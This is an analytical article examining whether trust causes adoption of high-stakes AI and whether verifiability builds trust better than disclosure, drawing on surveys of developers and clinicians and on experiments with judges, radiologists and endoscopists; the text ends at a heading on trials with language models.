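# Does trust drive the adoption of high-stakes AI, and does checking build it better than disclosure?

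## What is being claimed when people say that AI needs trust?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to risk harm from an AI system because they expect it to perform well. Many companies and governments hold that people will not use AI for consequential decisions until they trust it. This matters most in high-stakes uses, where an error can harm someone's health, safety or livelihood, take away their liberty, or lose them a large sum of money. The claim leads easily to a more hopeful argument, that developers will make their AI systems safe because unsafe ones will not sell.

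Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a company event in London, "If you don't trust it, you're not going to use it", which TechRadar used as its headline. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI call trustworthiness a prerequisite for developing and using the technology. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) quotes that line as an example of a common assumption in AI policy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, told *Fortune* that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success followed from its aim of building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Everett and colleagues also describe a global survey of 48,340 people, in which almost half were willing to trust AI in general, and trust was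 higher for healthcare AI than for AI in human resources.

These speakers do not all mean the same thing. Nadella was talking about users' attitudes, while the Commission was describing a property of a system. Amodei described buyers who want control, and a buyer can want control because they feel no trust. In July 2026 Nadella said that the industry had already lost people's trust. Business Today's *Create jobs, do not replace them* (2026) connected that loss to fears about jobs, which differ from doubts about whether a program gets a diagnosis right.

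### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and adoption

The most widely used definition of trust comes from the study of workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, described trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. The two definitions differ little. *Trust Us*, a paper on how the definitions fit together, proposes that people weigh this attitude against the risk they perceive, and so form an intention to rely on the agent.

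Trust requires risk. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a loan officer who uses an AI credit score. The officer can trust the score only if a default would cause harm and the officer understands that the score might be wrong.

Trustworthiness is how well a system performs and how safely it fails, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Engineers can build a trustworthy system, but they cannot build trust, as Everett and colleagues point out, because users infer from whatever cues they have whether a system deserves it, and those cues can mislead. Reliance is the act of following an AI output in a particular case. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician accepting a medical AI's prediction. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to start using a system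 and to keep using it.

Suppose a hospital buys software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. A radiologist thinks the software is poor, but hospital policy requires her to order a follow-up scan for every mark. The hospital has adopted the software, and she relies on it daily without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues described the same thing among employees, who will cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a manager punishes bad behaviour or if they have no alternative.

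Her patient hears that the computer found nothing and goes home relieved. He trusts the software, but if it misses one tumour in three, it isn't trustworthy. Another radiologist trusts the software but never opens it, because it takes longer to load than she takes to read a scan. Lee and See also mention operators who trust the automation but lack the time to engage it. The hospital could also keep paying for superb software while every doctor there distrusts it and ignores its marks.

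The patient needs the doctors to rely on the software appropriately, following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See give an example of over-reliance in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of under-reliance is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit of them. The number of users therefore cannot show whether their trust is justified. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that interpreting the research requires comparing people's behaviour with evidence of how good the system is.

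Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI. They hold that a person can rely on a chair but cannot trust it, because trust requires the possibility of betrayal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who reserves trust for agents, though she allows for artificial ones. Ordinary speakers seem less strict. Everett and colleagues cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The argument about adoption can hold either way, since it requires only an attitude that changes what people do. But the objection is a good reason to ask whom that attitude concerns, because a patient may simply trust the hospital and have no view of the software.

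### Four practices that people call transparency

People often propose transparency as a remedy for missing trust, and the word covers several practices. The hospital might tell patients that software read their scans. The developer might publish facts about the software, such as its error rate or the kinds of scan in its training data. Jacovi and colleagues list standard formats for such facts, such as "model cards" and "factsheets". Both the hospital and the developer would be making disclosures, which are statements that the recipient must take on the speaker's word unless someone checks them.

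An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output. It might be a coloured patch over the region of the scan that led to the mark. An explanation can help users even if it doesn't make the system more accurate. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right half the time, and an explanation that shows it is right more often for some groups of applicants than for others. The loan officer then has some idea when to believe the score. But an explanation can be mistaken, and a user who cannot test it still has to take someone's word for it.

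The developer can also make an output or a claim checkable. The software could put last year's scan beside this year's, so that the radiologist can measure for herself whether the shadow has grown. The developer could let an outside laboratory run the software on fresh scans and compare the results with the published error rate. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone other than the developer can establish that an output or a claim is correct, and verification cost is the time, expertise and money that the check takes. Both depend on who does the checking. A radiologist may be able to use the coloured patch to check a mark in seconds, but the patient can't.

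### Checking an answer, a record or a company

A radiologist who re-reads a scan learns whether the software's mark on that scan is right, but she has to do much of the work that the hospital bought the software to save. The hospital could instead check the software's track record by comparing a year of marks with biopsy results. This takes less work per scan, but it helps predict whether the next mark will be right only if the next patient and the next version of the software resemble the earlier ones. Jacovi and colleagues note that a medical classifier can do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with rarer features.

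In an audit, someone independent of the developer checks a system, or the developer itself, against a stated standard. Auditors can examine things that hospitals don't see, such as how the developer tests its updates, and many buyers can use the same audit. But most people will see only a certificate, so they have to trust the auditor. Everett and colleagues report a worry that developers could use badges for "trustworthy" AI to win trust their systems don't deserve, much as other companies exaggerate how green their products are.

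None of this obviously builds trust. The philosopher Annette Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home from work and then secretly follows them the entire way, which seems to end the trust. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car does not seem to end it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a threshold past which more monitoring means less trust.

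By that standard, a radiologist who re-reads every scan does not need to trust the AI. Checking can build trust only if checking some cases makes a person more willing to leave others unchecked. When people check every case, verifiability may well lead to adoption, but trust plays no part in it.

### Why buyers of AI advice often cannot judge it

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which the buyer judges by drinking it. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added this category in 1973 to an earlier scheme by Phillip Nelson. Expert services are the standard example. The seller usually knows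 what the customer needs, but Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) observe that the customer often cannot verify what they received, even after the service is finished.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with a piece of folk advice: have the mechanic leave the replaced part in the trunk of the car. An owner whose car runs again knows the fault is gone, but not whether fixing it took a new engine or a small adjustment. A dishonest mechanic can do too little (undertreatment), do too much (overtreatment), or do the right job and bill for a bigger one (overcharging). Medicine has the same problem. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. Other differences between doctors and the public might explain some of the gap, but we would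 expect such a gap if surgeons operate less freely on patients who can judge their advice.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, applies this economics to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When someone asks a chatbot for medical, legal or financial advice, the model takes the expert's place, and the user cannot adequately evaluate its expertise. If a chatbot says that a mole doesn't need a doctor's attention and nothing happens for a year, the answer may have been sound or the user may have been lucky. A contract clause that a chatbot drafted can go ten years before a dispute tests it.

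Some AI advice is easier to judge. If a chatbot cites a court case, anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute whether the case exists. A dermatologist who asks about the mole can examine it. So the same answer can be a credence good for a layperson and much closer to a search good for a professional.

Economists who study credence goods use "verifiability" in a narrow sense: the customer can confirm which treatment the expert provided, though perhaps not whether they needed it. A mechanic who leaves the old part in the customer's trunk, for example, shows that it was replaced. Liability is a rule that protects customers from a cheap treatment that fails to solve their problem. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, either verifiability or liability is enough to make honesty profitable, provided that customers are alike and that a customer who gets a diagnosis is in effect committed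 to treatment by the same expert. This gives some theoretical support to the hope that a market can keep people who sell advice honest. It is less clear how far the result applies to AI, because a person can put the same question to three chatbots in a minute, which makes the commitment condition look doubtful.

### The argument in three claims

With these terms in hand, the argument that AI needs trust, and that the need will make AI safe, comes to three claims:

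1. Trust causes adoption. People and organisations take up AI for high-stakes work because they trust it, and hold back when they do not.
2. Checking builds trust where disclosure does not. People come to trust a system when they, or someone independent, can test it, and a developer's own statements do little.
3. Developers will therefore make their systems safe in order to sell them.

Nadella's remark in London is an example of claim 1. Amodei's is a version of claim 3, which depends on claim 2 or something close to it. If buyers cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one (economists call this a market for lemons), a developer can win their trust with good publicity without paying for safety.

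A survey showing that people who trust AI use it more would not settle claim 1, because using AI may build trust, or something else, such as ease with computers, may lead to both. The claim would be weaker if people who distrust AI used it anyway because their employer required it or it saved them time, or if an experiment raised people's trust without changing how much they used AI.

Claim 2 would be weaker if developers' statements alone affected people's trust as much as a chance to check did, or if people who could check never did. A fall in trust after checking is harder to interpret. If the system is bad, checking should lower trust, so someone who thinks checking brings trust into line with trustworthiness can count the fall as a success, but someone who hoped checking would sell more software can't.

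Developers who neglect safety and lose no customers would be evidence against claim 3. Good conduct by a developer is weak evidence for it, because the law or the founders' convictions might explain the same conduct. The buyer may also not be the person at risk. When a hospital buys scanning software, a missed tumour harms the patient. If the hospital checks only for errors that cost it money, claims 1 and 2 could both be true and the patient would be no safer.

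## Do people adopt AI because they trust it?

People who say they trust an AI tool are usually more likely to say they intend to use it. This correlation, which is strong among clinicians, is the main evidence for claim 1. But software developers kept adopting AI while their trust in it fell, and experiments have found that factors other than trust also affect people's willingness to use it.

### Where trust and use rise together

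The most thorough evidence comes from health care. The meta-analysis *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2024) pools the results of 17 studies, with 3,871 health workers and medical students in total. The studies are about software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment or predicts how a patient will do. In ten of the samples, 1,840 people in total answered questions about trust. Their trust and their intention to use the software had a correlation of 0.66, or 0.73 after correcting for the imprecision of questionnaires, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

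The researchers started from the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, a standard theory of why people take up technology. It holds that people intend to use a tool when they expect it to improve their work and be easy to use, see that people around them approve of it, and have their organisation's support. The theory doesn't include trust, but trust correlated more strongly with intention (0.55 to 0.66) than any of these four factors did. When the researchers added trust to a statistical model with the other factors, it accounted for 29% to 35% of the variation that the model explained, more than any other factor. Perceived risk had a much weaker correlation with intention (−0.21) and added almost nothing once trust was in the model.

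*The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) models the results of 40 studies. In the model, people who expect AI to be useful trust it more and have a better attitude towards it, and trust and attitude then predict whether they intend to use it. Trust is therefore part of how expected usefulness leads to intended use, rather than a competing explanation. However, the poster abstract gives no effect sizes, and researchers using this kind of model assume the direction of each effect.

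What people trust also matters. *Modeling the influence of attitudes, trust, and beliefs on endoscopists' acceptance* studied endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera. Their acceptance of the AI tools available in their field depended on whether they trusted the particular tool to work and on their beliefs about AI. Their general attitude to AI had no direct effect. Improving that attitude may therefore not help a company sell them more software.

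Countries show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual collection of data about AI, compares each country's trust in AI with the share of its workers who intentionally used it at work in 2025. India and Nigeria ranked highest on both measures, while the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany ranked low on both. But India and Nigeria also have much younger workforces than Germany, which could raise both trust and use. Comparing countries also cannot show whether the people who trust AI within each country are the ones who use it.

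### Software developers used AI more while trusting it less

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs a large annual survey of developers. In 2023, the first year it asked about AI, 44% of developers used AI tools. According to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), the share rose to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, when almost half of all respondents used the tools daily.

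Developers' trust in AI tools fell as their use of them rose. Rowe (2025), in *Survey*, reported that 33% of developers trusted the tools' accuracy in 2025, down from 43% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who distrusted AI's output rose from 31% to 46%, according to TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI*. Favourable views of the tools fell from 72% to 60%. Among students learning to program, use rose from 63% to 73%, while the share with at least some trust in AI's accuracy fell from 49% to 37%.

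Published figures for trust in 2025 differ slightly. Rowe gives 33%, while Stack Overflow (2026) gives 31% in the results of its next survey. Both are well below the 2024 level. A more serious problem is that Stack Overflow added a neutral answer to the question in 2025, which makes the students' answers hard to compare between years. If the same change affected the whole survey, it could explain some of the fall in trust. But a neutral answer should also reduce distrust, which rose by 15 points, so most of the change was probably real.

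Many of these developers used AI without trusting it, contrary to Nadella's remark that people will not use what they don't trust. If the same people answered both questions, with 79% using AI and 46% distrusting its output, at least 25% did both.

In 2026 Stack Overflow changed the question. It asked how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents as part of their work, and instead of a scale it offered a choice of conditions. Stack Overflow received 14,304 answers:

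| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up everyone who expressed trust under some condition, just over 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison doesn't work because a programmer who checks every line could have said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy, and in 2026 that they trust AI when they can easily verify it, without changing their mind. Such a programmer, like the radiologist who re-reads every scan, hardly needs to trust the AI.

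The 6.6% who trust AI with important decisions come closest to the trust that claim 1 requires for high-stakes work. Developers' use of AI fits this answer fairly well. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, among those who develop with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know well and 61% use it to find bugs. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. A programmer can test familiar code before anyone else sees it, but a mistake in a live system may reach customers before the programmer catches it. Trust need not be the reason for the gap, though, because employers may forbid AI in live systems or the tools may be less useful there.

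Developers who use AI more still tend to view it more favourably. In 2026, 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 62% of all respondents. This pattern can hold even while use rises and trust falls. For example, better tools and pressure from managers might lead every programmer in a company to use AI more, while the enthusiasts still use it most. A survey in any single year would then find that people who like AI use it more, although liking it doesn't explain the growth. Trust may therefore affect who uses AI most without explaining why most people use it.

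Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, thinks a lack of trust slows the spread of AI. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, he said that adoption had moved faster than confidence and that the gap was affecting how quickly AI could scale. His claim is more careful than Nadella's, and the low use of AI in live systems gives it some support. But his company has a commercial interest in the idea, since it sells its archive of programmers' answers as a way to increase trust in AI.

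All of these figures come from people who chose to take part. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to answer. In 2026, Stack Overflow also reworded its question about AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so the figures from 2023 to 2025 are easier to compare with one another than with those for 2026. Programmers are also unusual because they can often check AI's work by running it.

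### Why the correlations settle little

Clinicians may use a diagnostic tool because they trust it, but they may also trust it because they have used it and it worked. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, participants read patient descriptions with an AI's recommendations, some of which were wrong. They trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.4 standard deviations less, even before anyone told them which ones were wrong. If clinicians adjust their trust to what they see a tool do, some of that trust must develop after they use it.

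Use can also lower trust. Rowe suggests that developers trust AI less as they gain experience with it. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that people who started using AI in 2025 were more sceptical from the beginning. Stack Overflow's survey does not follow the same people from year to year, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

The questionnaires' questions about trust also resemble their questions about usefulness. One item that researchers have used to measure clinicians' trust is "I believe AI could provide completely accurate diagnosis assistant service". A doctor who agrees is saying that the software performs well, and doctors naturally intend to use software that performs well. The item barely measures trust in the sense of a willingness to risk harm. One result in the clinician meta-analysis may reflect this overlap. In two of the three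 models that included trust, the estimated effect of ease of use turned negative, which would mean that clinicians prefer software that is harder to use. Such results often appear when several questions measure nearly the same thing.

A general attitude toward technology could also influence both answers. If enthusiasm for new technology had a correlation of 0.85 with both trust and the intention to use AI, then trust and intention would have a correlation of about 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85), even if neither affected the other. This is almost exactly the correlation the meta-analysis found. Nobody has shown that enthusiasm is so strongly related to trust and intention, and in one of the models, a measure of people's readiness to try new things had little effect once trust was included. But people whose mood made all their answers more positive or more negative would produce a similar result.

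Intending to use AI is also different from using it. Only three of the 18 samples in the clinician meta-analysis, with 478 people, measured actual use. Intention and use were highly correlated in these samples, at 0.85, but three samples are too few to show what happens in hospitals generally. The researchers also could not compare clinicians who were free to refuse the software with those who had to use it, because too few studies recorded whether use was voluntary. That comparison is the most important missing evidence for claim 1, because required use is weak evidence of trust.

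People's plans to adopt AI can change more than their behavior, as an experiment with German tax advisers shows. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers gave advisers information about how far AI could automate certain occupations, and the advisers changed their beliefs and their stated plans to adopt AI. But the researchers found no effect on hiring in job advertisements, and they could rule out even moderate changes. They also offered the advisers information about AI products, to see who would take a small practical step. The automation information had little effect on how many clicked through, perhaps because about 81% were doing so anyway. A firm can buy AI without changing its job advertisements, so the study does not show that the advisers failed to act on their plans.

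### Supporting AI without trusting it

*Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people will support AI that they don't trust. In October 2022, the researchers described imaginary AI systems to 1,008 Americans. The systems drove cars, flew armed drones, performed surgery, moderated social media or helped the police with surveillance. They also varied in how independently they acted, how accurate they were, and who regulated them. After each description, respondents rated how much they supported using AI in this way and how much they trusted it.

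Support was higher than trust in all five areas, which the researchers call the trust paradox. But the gap was small, ranging from 0.045 for social media moderation to 0.059 for police surveillance on a scale from 0 to 1. People also did not strongly distrust the systems. In the study's baseline scenario, average support was 3.27 on a five-point scale and average trust was 3.10, both slightly above the midpoint.

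Support and trust also responded to the same things. When the system was right 99% of the time instead of 85%, support rose by 0.39 points and trust by 0.37. When it acted without human oversight, support fell by 0.13 and trust by 0.12. People seem to answer the two questions in almost the same way, which makes the result look less like a paradox. It also gives claim 1 little support, because people probably judged how good each system sounded and based both answers on that.

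The researchers ran a second experiment on why people support AI. Four beliefs seemed to matter: that they might miss out if others use it, that its benefits exceed its risks, that it is an efficient substitute for human work, and that later safeguards will make it safer. Transparency about how the technology works had no significant effect. But the same four beliefs helped explain trust, with nearly identical results, so they cannot explain why support would be higher than trust.

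Supporting a technology is also different from using it. Someone who approves of police surveillance will probably never operate the software, and may expect the police to use it on other people. Later writers have still drawn broad conclusions from the study. *Beyond the machine* cites it among research showing that trust is essential for society to adopt AI, and in the next sentence cites it as finding that people may be willing to use AI they don't fully trust.

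### What else changes people's use of AI

Researchers can test claim 1 by raising people's trust and recording what they do. They can also change something other than the tool's reliability and see whether use changes anyway.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck. In each of 50 rounds, the worker chose a category and then saw an AI's suggestion. If the two differed, the worker could keep their own answer or switch. Almog told all the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time. They also knew that a personnel specialist would rate them and that they might get a second job at double the pay.

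Some workers learned that the specialist would see only how accurate their final answers were, while others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The second group switched in 26.2% of rounds, compared with 30.5% for the first. In rounds where the AI disagreed with the worker, the difference was about 8 percentage points. The second group was also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%, so these workers gave up correct answers, and perhaps a better-paid job, to look less dependent on the AI.

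Almog assigned the workers to these groups at random and told them the same things about the AI, so the groups should have trusted it equally. They relied on it to different degrees because they worried about how they would look. They had reason to worry. When Almog later asked some of the workers to rate one another, they marked a colleague down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer, although their own pay depended only on how accurate that colleague would be. Almog also assured the specialist that all the workers had good records, and told the workers so, but this made no difference.

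In Almog's model, a worker switches to the AI's answer when *p* is less than *κ* − *λ*, where *p* is how sure the worker is of their own answer, *κ* is the chance that the AI is right, and *λ* is the penalty the worker expects for switching, measured in lost accuracy. If nobody is watching, *λ* is zero, and a worker who is 80% sure should switch if the AI is right 85% of the time. If the expected penalty is 0.10, the threshold falls to 75% and the same worker keeps their own answer. A worker who is just as sure but thinks the AI is right only 75% of the time would also keep their own answer, even with nobody watching. An employer who sees staff ignoring an AI therefore can't tell from their behaviour whether they distrust it or are embarrassed to use it.

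The experiment is limited evidence about claim 1. Almog calls the workers' choice "adoption", but they were deciding whether to rely on an AI that their employer had already adopted. Sorting pictures is not high-stakes work, though the workers could lose some money. And visibility reduced switching by only about a seventh, so trust could matter too.

Managers have more say over adoption. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said how likely they were to adopt or expand AI in their teams, and whether they would argue for it within their organisation.

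The video about displacement reduced both by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Roughly two in three managers who saw it scored below the average of those who saw the neutral video. The productivity video had no significant average effect. More than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, so many had little left to learn from it. The productivity video increased willingness to argue for AI by around 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams seldom used AI.

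Managers reacted more to evidence about what AI might do to their employees' jobs than to evidence that it works, which suggests that doubt about whether it works was not their main reason for holding back. Concern about jobs is also common among the public. Stanford HAI reports that 64% of American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. A more accurate system would not ease that worry and might make it worse.

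Still, the displacement video may have affected trust as well. Managers who watched it saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI, and the researchers found that these two changes explained the video's effect about equally. If some of those managers also came to doubt that AI would perform well, part of the effect would support claim 1. The managers also reported their plans within minutes of watching the video, and the researchers did not track what they did afterward.

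Willingness to use AI also depends on the kind of work. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), researchers asked managers at 1,435 German firms whether they would use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee if they needed more capacity. The researchers varied the complexity of the work, and managers were less willing to use AI for more complex work. They might have trusted AI less with such work, or just thought it was less capable. Managers who already used AI were more willing to use it in place of a new employee, but the effect of complexity did not differ significantly between users and non-users.

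Employers often decide to adopt AI before anyone asks whether their staff trust it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots could do some of the work. Most employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots, many provided their own versions, and training was common. These efforts increased adoption and narrowed the gaps in use between demographic groups. Staff can also be willing to use AI but lack support from their employer. In *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, a survey of health workers in Saudi Arabia, 71.6% were willing to use AI, but only 37.0% thought their organisation provided enough resources and support for it.

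Training may also make workers trust AI more, so the Danish results don't rule out trust as one of the steps towards adoption. But the employer acts first, and any trust from training comes afterwards. This suggests a narrower version of claim 1, that trust has most influence when people are free to refuse AI and can't easily check its work. Most of the evidence from developers and office workers doesn't come from such situations, and the evidence from clinicians, whose patients have more to lose, is mainly about what they intend to do.

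## How do professionals use AI advice when the stakes are high?

Professionals usually give AI advice some weight, but many would make better decisions if they followed it more often or were better at judging when to override it. Distrust is one possible reason they don't, but experiments have found that people also reject good advice because they overrate their own judgement, and that they misjudge which cases an AI will get wrong.

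### Following AI at the right times

How often professionals follow AI advice does not show whether they rely on it appropriately, because they may follow it in the wrong cases. Suppose two radiologists, Anna and Ben, read the same 100 scans and decide whether each patient needs a follow-up. The AI is right about 80 of the scans and wrong about 20. Anna and Ben each follow it on 80 scans, but not the same 80:

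| | AI right (80 scans) | AI wrong (20 scans) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist follows the AI | Correct decision: Anna 75, Ben 64 | Over-reliance: Anna 5, Ben 16 |
| Radiologist overrides the AI | Under-reliance: Anna 5, Ben 16 | Correct decision: Anna 15, Ben 4 |

Anna makes 90 correct decisions and Ben makes 68. The AI alone would make 80. When there are only two possible answers, overriding the AI helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. It is wrong in 15 of Anna's 20 overrides but only 4 of Ben's 20. Ben follows the AI 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so he would do just as well if he chose which scans to override at random.

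Agreeing with the AI is also different from relying on it, because Anna might have reached the same conclusion alone. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they know what people decide without the AI.

### Judges who override at the same rate with different results

Bail judges in many American courts see an algorithm's estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm there predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention, but the judges made the final decision. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

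A judge may override the algorithm because she accepts more risk than its designers did, even if she agrees with its predictions. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. This required estimating what detained defendants would have done if released. Courts in the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could base these estimates on similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

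About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and the defendants they overrode it for looked similar on paper.

The skilled judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay bail, while the unskilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The unskilled judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 12 points at its lowest.

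These results depend on estimates of what detained defendants would have done, although several methods and definitions of misconduct led to similar conclusions. If the estimates are right, requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would reduce misconduct overall, but the city would lose what its best judges add.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from a more accurate AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy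 against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and when they saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer. But their accuracy did not improve on average, because the AI made them more accurate when it gave a very low probability of disease and less accurate when its estimate was in the middle of the range. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

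Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's estimates with their own. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that multiplies the odds by four, which makes them 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The AI detects the same shadow and nothing else, so its estimate is also 31%. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 31%. If she counts the shadow a second time, the odds become 16 to 9, and her estimate rises to 64%. Even if she gives the AI's evidence only a quarter of the weight of her own, her estimate rises to 39%.

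In the researchers' model, people whose only mistake is giving the AI's estimate too little weight still benefit from seeing it, though less than they could. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why the AI made some of the radiologists' estimates worse, but double counting can. Given how the radiologists used the AI, the researchers calculated that a hospital should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate.

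### Endoscopists who used advice well, and radiologists who followed it into error

Other doctors have combined AI advice with their own judgement more successfully. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) showed 21 endoscopists 504 short videos of growths in the colon and asked them whether each was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous. The endoscopists diagnosed all the growths without AI advice, then again with it at least two weeks later. Laboratory analysis of the tissue established the correct diagnoses.

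Correct advice from the AI multiplied the endoscopists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while incorrect advice cut those odds almost in half. The AI was right much more often than wrong, so the endoscopists' overall accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

The endoscopists paid attention to how certain the AI seemed. It did not explain its diagnoses, but its label could change as the video played, and the endoscopists took a changing label as a sign of doubt. When they had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if they thought its confidence was very high, and 28% of the time if they thought it was very low. They were also less likely to switch if they had been very sure of their own diagnosis. Their impressions were useful because the AI was more accurate when it seemed more confident.

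Reverberi and colleagues conclude that the endoscopists and the AI together did better than either alone. The margin over the AI is small or absent, depending on how one counts the cases where the AI gave no clear answer. The AI was 79.3% accurate if those cases count as errors and 84.5% accurate if they are left out. The endoscopists always worked without advice first, so practice could explain some of their improvement, though nobody told them which answers were right.

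It isn't clear why the endoscopists did better than the radiologists. The radiologists saw the AI's exact probabilities, so they had at least as much information about its certainty. The endoscopists may have been better at interpreting a wavering label than the radiologists were at interpreting a number, but no experiment has compared the two.

Doctors can also follow AI far too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced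 radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment shows that a good early record can lead even experts to follow bad advice, but not how often this happens in hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made an unusually large share of them wrong.

Doctors also need skill to override AI well, and they may lose that skill if they seldom work without AI. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, reports that endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterward.

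### Trials with language models

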